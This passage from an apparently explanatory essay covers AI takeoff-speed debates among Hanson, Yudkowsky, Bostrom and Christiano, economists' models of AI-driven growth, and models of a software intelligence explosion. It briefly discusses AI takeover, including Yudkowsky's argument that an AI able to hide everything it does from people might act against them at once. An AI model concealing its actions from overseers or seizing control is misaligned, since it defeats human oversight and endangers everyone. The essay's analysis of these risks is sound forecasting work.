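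Hanson made a different argument against one team pulling far ahead in *How Different AGI Software*, written after the Go program AlphaGo had renewed the debate. Firms sometimes leap ahead because a single invention can transform one product. Nations grow much more smoothly because their output combines thousands of products, so any one invention matters little. A general AI would have to be competent at about as many tasks as a nation is, so it should improve as nations do, through the work of many teams that share what they learn. For one small team to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, its discovery would have to be far larger and more general than software discoveries normally are. Hanson asked his opponents for a dataset of software projects that showed AI to be an exception. Until they produced one, he thought foom possible but said it had received more attention than its importance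 justified. He was calling the idea overblown only in a fairly narrow sense, since he still forecast explosive growth himself.

### Returns and recalcitrance

Yudkowsky eventually decided that historical comparisons could support almost any conclusion. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) lists many such comparisons and finds that they contradict one another. The paper focuses instead on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further thinking improves when better thinking goes into designing minds.

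He illustrates the question with an argument against Ray Kurzweil, who expected computing to keep improving at its usual rate even after machines became superintelligent. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so a chip design that takes us a year and a half would take them 47 seconds. Alexander points out that other inputs would limit the pace long before that, and chip factories are an obvious candidate. But the example shows that a trend that depends on human researchers might not continue at the same rate without them.

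The paper also uses evolution more carefully than the 2008 posts did. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so the step from ape to human can't have required a vast number of separate inventions. This puts a lower limit on the returns to improving a brain between the ape level and ours, but not above the human level.

Nick Bostrom reduced the question to a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

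Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further with a given amount of effort. Near human level, optimisation power should rise because investors put in more money and the system starts to do some of the work. The system reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover when it contributes more than everyone else. After that, every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain, and whether progress speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes.

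Suppose that a system at human level (I = 1) does nearly all the work, so that O = I, and that it starts out improving at a rate of one human level per year. Its later progress depends on R:

| Recalcitrance | Time to 2× | Time to 4× | Time to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as ability rises (R = 1/I) | 6 months | 9 months | 1 year |
| Stays the same (R = 1) | 8 months | 17 months | 7 years |
| Rises with the square root of ability (R = √I) | 10 months | 2 years | 61 years |
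| Rises in step with ability (R = I) | 1 year | 3 years | 999 years |

The first doubling takes between six months and a year in every row, so observing it would tell people little about which takeoff was under way. By the time the takeoffs clearly differed, the fastest would be nearly over.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near human level. Researchers might be missing only one important idea, they might have a hardware overhang, or the system might learn to read well and then absorb most of what people have written. But recalcitrance may instead jump near human level, just where the takeoff is supposed to begin, because a machine that learns from human writing can reach roughly that level by copying but has to discover things for itself to go further.

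The formula doesn't show which of these possibilities is correct, because it is close to a definition, and some value of R fits any observed speed. Nobody had measured R by 2014, but the formula did make the disagreement clearer, since two people who agree about how much effort will go into AI can see that they differ about R.

Bostrom also used terms differently from later writers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, records that he called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A ten-month takeoff was therefore moderate by his definition, though most people would find it alarmingly quick.

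### How fast "slow" is

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, took over the gradualist side of the debate with his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling likewise comes before the first two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in T years grows at an average of 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. The historical doubling times below come from Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth*.

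| Period | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1000 | 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 1765 to 1860 | about 100 years | 0.7% |
| 1960 to 1975 | 15 years | 4.7% |
| Since 1995 | more than 20 years | under 3.5% |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | 4 years | 19% |
| The one-year doubling | 1 year | 100% |

Growth in his slow takeoff is about four times as fast as it was during the world economy's quickest doubling so far. The economy is not already approaching that rate, since its doubling time shortened until about 1975 and has lengthened since then.

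"Slow" describes the economy here, and AI research could move much faster. In a later online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano imagined AI that makes the entire field of AI research twice as productive. He said it might double the pace again within six months, and again three months after that. This would be an intelligence explosion inside a slow takeoff. Alexander adds that Christiano gave a fast takeoff, as Christiano defined it, about a one in three chance, so citing him as an authority for dismissing rapid takeoff misreads him.

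He also argued that a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones arrive. Yudkowsky objected that this treats the date of superintelligence as fixed. If gradual progress also delays superintelligence, people in 2021 might wait longer for the large effects.

### The slightly worse version

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. Suppose a project could raise a certain sum to build an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, another project could have raised half as much to build an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and then collected six months of enormous profits. Competition for such profits would lead projects to build the intermediate systems first.

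He also uses it to answer the comparison with apes. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could release abilities that selection had never favoured. AI companies, however, select for usefulness, so if a simple change would make their systems ten times as useful, somebody will probably have made it already.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version will exist but denies that it will have nearly the same effect, because small improvements can produce very different results. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of our influence on the planet. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to behave, but one that could hide everything might act at once.

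He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor of a chain reaction is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At a factor of 0.999, a single fission leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 the reaction can grow without limit. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

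The nuclear comparison shows that a tiny improvement can decide whether growth continues, but not that the growth will be fast. If each round is 1.001 times the size of the last, a thousand rounds multiply the reaction by only 2.7. Nuclear rounds can take less than a millionth of a second. If each round were an AI model that took three months to build, a thousand of them would take 250 years. A sudden takeoff therefore requires a factor well above 1 or very short rounds, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish either. Alexander doubts that the comparison fits, because an AI's improvements don't decay as a dying reaction does. An AI that can reliably improve itself will eventually become far more capable, and how soon depends on how long each step takes.

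Alexander also thinks Yudkowsky's view requires an odd pattern of progress, in which AI helps a little with research, then becomes no more useful for a long stretch even as it improves, and then suddenly can do everything. In real laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems, so partial help is clearly possible. This seems right to me as a default expectation, but the history of technology includes three or four real sudden jumps, so the odds of another are above zero.

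They also disagreed about whether economic output is worth watching. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until the world abruptly ended, because regulation would keep useful AI off the market. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. Christiano answered that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and data centres, and that some countries would allow it. The two men expected much the same world until very late, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming vindication without having forecast anything.

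### Go and language models

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days, as evidence against Hanson. The program used a single neural network and no human games, so centuries of Go knowledge were unnecessary. One laboratory had built it without buying specialised parts from a wider industry. Computer Go had also gone from far below professional level to far above it in about two years, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

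Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He still expected an AI as broad as the economy to need many tools combined in complicated ways. Christiano attributed the rapid progress in Go to increased funding. He said that individual programmers had written Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest, and he did not expect similar neglect once companies were investing trillions in AI.

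Yudkowsky's argument about accumulated expertise was the stronger one, at least for Go. The program provides almost no evidence about self-improvement, because getting better at Go did not make it better at designing Go programs.

Language models were a harder test for Hanson because they are broad. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a wide range of written tasks after training mainly to predict text. Yudkowsky thought this refuted the expectation that each field would need its own machinery. Alexander reports that his readers disagreed about whether the progress was sudden. Matthew Barnett showed that the GPT models roughly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that nobody could have predicted from that trend which abilities would appear, or when. Both were right, because a smooth curve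 in one measurement can coexist with a jump in what people can do with a system. Anyone who predicts gradual progress therefore has to say which measurement will stay smooth.

Scaling also weakened part of Yudkowsky's original view. The gains came from larger training runs that people designed and paid for, and he later conceded that AI might stay at an interesting level below superintelligence for a while before any rapid takeoff.

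### The record since

Hanson's expectations about technology have held up badly. Brain emulation did not come first, and general learning methods replaced much of the specialised machinery he thought AI would need. His expectation that nobody would get far ahead of everyone else has held up much better. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved the same five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with one system being far ahead of all others, though one could still take such a lead later.

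The 2021 exchange produced one clear bet, which was also about the olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. The result favoured Yudkowsky, but it is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff, and both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Epoch AI adds that the five problems AI solved happened to be no harder than ones it could already solve. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that every model failed the sixth problem, which was the hardest.

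Later progress in mathematics is more informative. Christiano had predicted in 2021 that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks. In November 2026, sixteen months after the olympiad medals, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Progress in mathematics was therefore faster than Christiano had predicted. It did not match Yudkowsky's predictions either, because the change took many months, involved several companies, and came after weaker versions.

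Christiano did better with programming. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programmers considerably before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the same technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so his forecast earns little credit for either outcome.

No one can yet apply Christiano's test, because world output is still growing at only a few per cent a year. Shorter timelines also make it harder for a takeoff to count as slow. If output grew by 3 per cent in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25 per cent in each of the next three years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. If a superintelligence arrived before then and doubled the economy within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, even if AI had improved smoothly.

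## 2017 to 2026: economists on whether human-level AI would change everything

Economists have mostly assumed that capable machines will exist and asked how much more the world would produce with them. Their answers range from a gain too small to notice to economic growth of 30 per cent a year. They differ largely because they make different assumptions about how much of the work machines would take over and how much the work left to people would slow the rest.

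### The tasks that remain

Both sides use versions of a model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017). It treats the economy as a long list of tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and output depends on all the tasks together:

Y = A(∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Y is output, Xᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and A is the general level of technology. A negative ρ means that plenty of one task cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited X-ray readings but no nurses cannot treat many patients.

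Suppose a firm of ten people completes one order a day, and nine tenths of the work on each order becomes instant. If all ten people can do the remaining tenth, the firm can complete at most ten orders a day, the same ceiling Thorstad applied to research. If only one of them knows how to do the remaining tenth, the firm still completes one order a day and has nine idle employees.

Aghion and colleagues combine this with the economist William Baumol's observation that when an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and its share of the economy often shrinks, as happened to farming. Spending shifts to whatever is essential and hard to improve. The model can therefore produce steady growth even as machines take over nearly all tasks. If they take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and ρ is −1, income per person eventually grows by 2 per cent a year. After 300 years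 people do only 5 per cent of the tasks, and growth is still 2 per cent. In a simulation of this kind, workers end up with about two thirds of all income, because the few things they still do are scarce.

This result requires that some tasks are never automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the model allows explosive growth if AI takes over all production and research. Human-level AI that also controlled capable robots could come close to that case. Anyone who cites the model against explosive growth therefore has to say which tasks such machines could not do, or could do only at a higher cost than people.

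### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, which doubles world output in under three years. The report starts from two contrasting trends. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, but over the past 10,000 years growth has sped up enormously. Hanson also relied on this long-run acceleration.

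Davidson explained both records with one feedback loop. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more machine workers even without more children. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", and he thought stagnation was plausible too.

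Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate the strength of this feedback loop. American data suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. If doubling the stock of machines, including machine workers, would double output by itself, then doubling research effort as well would multiply output by 2.5. Each round of investment would then pay for a larger one, and growth would accelerate. Growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling the machines alone multiplies output by more than about 1.6. Ideas get harder to find in this model, but the number of researchers grows with the economy, which is no longer true of human populations.

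Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated what would happen without any new technology. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips and electricity to match one worker cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested a fifth of its income could then add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. If the brain does ten times as many operations, which is possible on some estimates, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, which can cost $100,000 each for industrial robots. Falling chip prices strengthen the argument, but it still depends on the brain's operations per second, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

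Governments might forbid much of this, but Erdil and Besiroglu think they would be unlikely to succeed for long. They point to England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers defeated both bans. The example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can keep machines out of its own hospitals and courtrooms, where violators would be easier to find.

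### Acemoglu's small number

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, explains that he multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average saving on the affected tasks. About 20 per cent of the economy consists of tasks exposed to AI, and he counts 23 per cent of that, or 4.6 per cent of the total. A total gain below 1 per cent over the decade implies that AI cuts the cost of those tasks by less than about 22 per cent.

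Even if AI did those tasks for nothing, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6 per cent. Acemoglu was estimating the effect of tools that save some money on a small part of the economy, and he may have been right about them. But his figure assumes that machines don't do nearly all the work, so it can't show what would happen if they could. The formula also works only for small changes. If every task in the economy cost half as much, the same resources would produce twice the output, but the formula would give a gain of only 50 per cent. It also has no term for AI that speeds up research, which is the central part of Davidson's argument.

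Acemoglu's estimate is uncertain even within his own framework. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and reached 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the framework to newer data. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, a much lower threshold than being able to do the whole job.

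### What free thinking would be worth

Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0 the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and at 1 no task is essential. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

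Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less at the 0.3 they prefer. They estimate that all the work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of the economy. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 per cent (their draft rounds this down to 18). In a journal article that summer, Jones also got 19 per cent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He assumed that cognitive work made up half of all inputs, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

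Erdil and Besiroglu did a similar calculation in 2023, but found that output could rise 100-fold with a tenth of the tasks still unautomated. They assumed a higher σ of 0.5 and let all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, as in the firm where all ten people could finish an order. The table shows how many times larger output becomes under each assumption.

| Share of work that becomes free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
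|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 10,000 |

The firm's output could rise at most tenfold because every order needed the same mix of work. A whole economy can exceed that limit by changing its mix to use more of whatever has become cheaper. But accountants cannot become electricians in a month, so the column that assumes nobody changes jobs is probably the better guide to the first few years. Even after that, the 100-fold figure is probably too high. Erdil and Besiroglu took their σ from studies of how capital substitutes for labour, and Jones and Tonetti show that this is not the same as how one task substitutes for another. A 100-fold gain would also have to arrive within about 18 years for growth to average 30 per cent.

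In every column, most of the gain comes at the end. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in history. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

They then simulate a future in which automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Even the slower version ends in an explosion if machines eventually take over every task, but not until the next century.

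These dates deserve less trust than the logic. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Halving ChatGPT's estimates cuts the calculated lead of machines over people in private business from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The slower simulation also assumes that AI will continue the past pattern of automation, which is the point in dispute.

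The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts most of the model but rejects its dates. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at nearly all economically important physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. After that, energy and other physical inputs would limit growth, but human labour mostly would not. The evidence for 2030 is thin, because it extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work such as wiring houses and running kindergartens. Still, the disagreement is now a fairly narrow one about when robots will be good enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

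### The economy in 2026

By July 2026, Noah Smith thought that machines smarter than people had arrived and that "the world remains much the same". In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he wrote that productivity growth was decent but unremarkable and that AI had not significantly disrupted employment. AI had started to solve old problems in mathematics, but long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than it had ten years earlier. The most visible change in the economy was a boom in data centres.

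Smith also noted that people were staying in their jobs longer. This could be a sign of security, but it also happens when firms hire fewer people and workers have nowhere to move. Total employment can look healthy while newcomers struggle to find a first job, so it is a poor early measure of AI's effect on work.

All this counts against anyone who expected highly intelligent machines to transform the economy within months. It also fits the history of computing. Computing power has become roughly 100 million times cheaper since the early 1970s, while American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) adds that information technology's share of the economy has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 per cent since the 1980s, because prices fell as fast as use grew. He also cites radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said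 in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiologists are now more numerous and better paid, because they do much more than read scans.

Slow effects so far are much weaker evidence about later ones. In the table, making a third of the work free adds little, even in a world where making all of it free would add an enormous amount. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, machines eventually do everything. In another, a few tasks always need people, and a third version falls in between. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures of 2026 which one the world was on. The faster simulation is easier to judge because its growth starts at 4.2 per cent, so an economy still growing at its usual pace has not yet begun to behave like the computer industry.

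Electricity is the usual precedent for delay. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, according to Rinehart (2026) in written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly. The comparison is imperfect because factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, while a system that can do a whole job may need less rebuilding around it. But believers in explosive growth could also cite electricity's slow spread to excuse any failed forecast. They would have to admit that they were wrong if machines could do nearly every task cheaply, including the physical ones, and growth stayed at 2 per cent for another ten years.

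Growth may also be the wrong measure of AI's effects. Writing in Conversable Economist, an editor of the journal that published Jones's article expects modest growth effects for a decade or two but thinks better health could matter more to people than higher output. Weak links may also make AI more dangerous, because breaking one link can break the whole chain. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An AI could do such damage long before it visibly affected growth.

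### Bursts instead of an explosion

Smith returned to the subject in Noahpinion in November 2026, arguing that economists should not expect output to rise smoothly as AI improves, because other technologies haven't worked that way. A new machine does little for an industry's productivity until it is good enough to be worth buying. Productivity then jumps and soon levels off. Smith cites research on electrification and on computer-equipped factory machines, and calls the results "little local Singularities". Steady progress in AI could therefore remake the economy as AI crosses one such threshold after another.

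How sudden this would feel depends on how many thresholds AI crosses at once. Suppose an economy has 100 equal industries, and each doubles its output when AI becomes good enough. If one industry reaches that threshold each year, AI adds about 1 per cent to annual growth, and few people notice. If twenty reach it in the same year, output rises by about a fifth. Smith's historical examples show that steady progress in a laboratory can produce abrupt change in the wider economy, but we can't tell from them which case is more likely, because AI is more general than a factory machine and could cross many thresholds together.

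Jones and Tonetti's arithmetic supports Smith better than his own examples do. They get 19 per cent by assuming that machines do all cognitive work infinitely well, so a superintelligence could not beat that figure by being better at cognitive work, whether it appeared overnight or took twenty years to develop. It would have to take over physical tasks as well, or invent machines that could. Smith thinks robotics looks solvable with the kind of AI that already exists. If he is right, steady progress is enough to transform the economy, and an intelligence explosion would mainly make that happen sooner. If robots need ideas that present methods cannot supply, superhuman researchers might determine whether the economy becomes completely different or just a richer version of today's.

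He is less convincing when he doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the scientific and political events of the past century happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. It estimates that once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. The 25-fold figure combines a tenfold gain in efficiency with 2.5 times as many chips, and those trends may not last. But voters, courts and cabinets would still work at human speed, and Kennedy's advisers needed most of the thirteen days they had.

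## 2023 to 2026: a formula for the feedback loop in AI research

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who had published a report on explosive growth two years earlier, built a model of takeoff around computing power. Such models measure AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a company uses ten times as much computing power in a training run, and better methods make each unit go three times as far, effective compute rises thirtyfold. According to the paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson modelled all the inputs to AI progress, including chip research and rising spending on chips. He also had AI take over the work gradually, so the feedback could begin before machines could do everything.

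Most later work uses a simpler model to work out whether software progress would speed up or slow down if AI already did all the research and the stock of chips stayed the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Davidson.

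### The equation

The simpler model borrows an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's needed to train an equally good model, A has tripled. E is the amount of research labour, with each AI system counted as the number of human researchers it could replace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time, and β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves.

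The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate at which software improves:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which software improves. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises that rate by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve, so a laboratory that never hired more researchers would slow down.

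Full automation changes this because the number of researchers no longer depends on hiring. If new software needs half as much computing power to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. So E is proportional to A, or E = kA, and the growth rate becomes:

(kA)^λ ÷ A^β = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

When λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. When λ is smaller, the rate falls. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio called the returns to research effort:

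r = λ/β > 1

In plain terms, r is the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose r is 1.5 and a laboratory doubles its AI workforce. Its software eventually becomes 2.8 times as good (2^1.5), so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, a bigger increase than the original doubling. If r is 0.5, the software becomes only 1.4 times as good. AI would still be improving AI, but each round would add proportionally less than the one before.

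As Ord points out, Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985, except that his machines improved hardware. His four-year model is the special case where λ = 1 and β = 0.

The meaning of r varies between papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β does, but the two can differ in size. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which gives a ratio of 1.25 but an r of only 1.08 under Ord's definition.

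### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated, because the same equation should describe human research. If software quality and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times quality doubles divided by the number of times effort doubles over the same period.

In computer chips, for example, research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, according to the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. Effort doubled just over four times while transistor density doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5.

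Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the American economy as a whole, a 25 per cent gain in productivity from each doubling of research effort, implies an r of only about 0.3. This is so far from the value of 5 for chips that neither can be used as an estimate for AI software. The chip figure is also somewhat too high for this purpose. As Chan and colleagues note, Bloom's group measured research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, and r is lower if only labour grows.

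*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveyed ways to make such estimates and applied them to software. According to *GATE*, it found returns of about 1.25 across fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it the most detailed study of the subject. The DeepMind paper concludes that returns may be high enough for runaway growth in software, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

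In their 2025 Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Davidson relied heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and his colleagues had published the year before. Several of the papers that estimate r to be above 1 therefore share the same few data sets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The most useful of the newer estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, then compared the growth in papers with existing estimates of how fast software had improved. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent interval was about 1.07 to 3.2 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7 for the other two fields. The last two intervals include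 values at which progress would slow.

At face value, these figures make acceleration more likely than not in all three fields. But a paper count is a crude measure of effort. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique that owes much to work in computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

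They also tried a measure that doesn't count papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's annual spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing power made up about two thirds of the research budget. Weighting the two inputs by their budget shares implies that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency in language models grew about threefold a year over the same period, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1 rather than above it.

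That result depends heavily on the threefold figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho found that published estimates ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess had risen to tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold progress would raise the OpenAI estimate of r from 0.96 to 2. The ends of his interval would put it at 0.6 and 3.4, so uncertainty about this one number leaves open whether progress would speed up or fade.

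### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. The central estimates, averaged over the three fields, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

They start the clock at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software takes to double the efficiency of training. For the pace to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine and add the times together:

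4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

With λ = 0.7, the same calculation instead gives λ − β = −0.31, so each doubling takes about 1.24 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Takes, if λ = 1.40 | Time since the start | Takes, if λ = 0.70 | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
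| 2nd | 3.4 months | 8 months | 5.6 months | 10 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 11 months | 6.9 months | 17 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 10.6 months | 3 years |
| 9th | 2 weeks | 17 months | 25 months | 9 years |

At a constant pace, nine doublings would take a little over three years. With the lower λ, they take nine years, and the tenth doubling would take more than two and a half years.

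In the fast case, software improves about 13-fold in the first year, which would have taken between 16 and 17 months at the old pace. Progress speeds up much more over the next five months, which contain almost two years of progress at the old pace. In the equation, software quality then becomes infinite at about month 19. Chan and colleagues reject the infinite value because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The tenfold pace comes only two months before the point where the model certainly fails, so the model may already be unreliable by then.

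The 17-month calculation also has a debatable starting point, the present pace of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or roughly a human working day. Dividing one figure by the other gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. The leading companies employ thousands, so a workforce of millions would presumably speed up research as soon as it started work, and the calculation leaves out this jump.

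It is easy to see why they left it out. Suppose a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million overnight. With λ at 1.40, software progress becomes about 400,000 times as fast, and the first doubling takes 30 seconds instead of 4.5 months. With λ at 0.7, it takes about five hours. Neither time is believable, because researchers have to run experiments and wait for the results. Ho and Whitfill explain that economists designed the equation for a world in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and that it sets no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which suddenly adding many researchers achieves much less, but its extra parameter makes it harder to estimate from data.

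### A value of λ that few economists would accept

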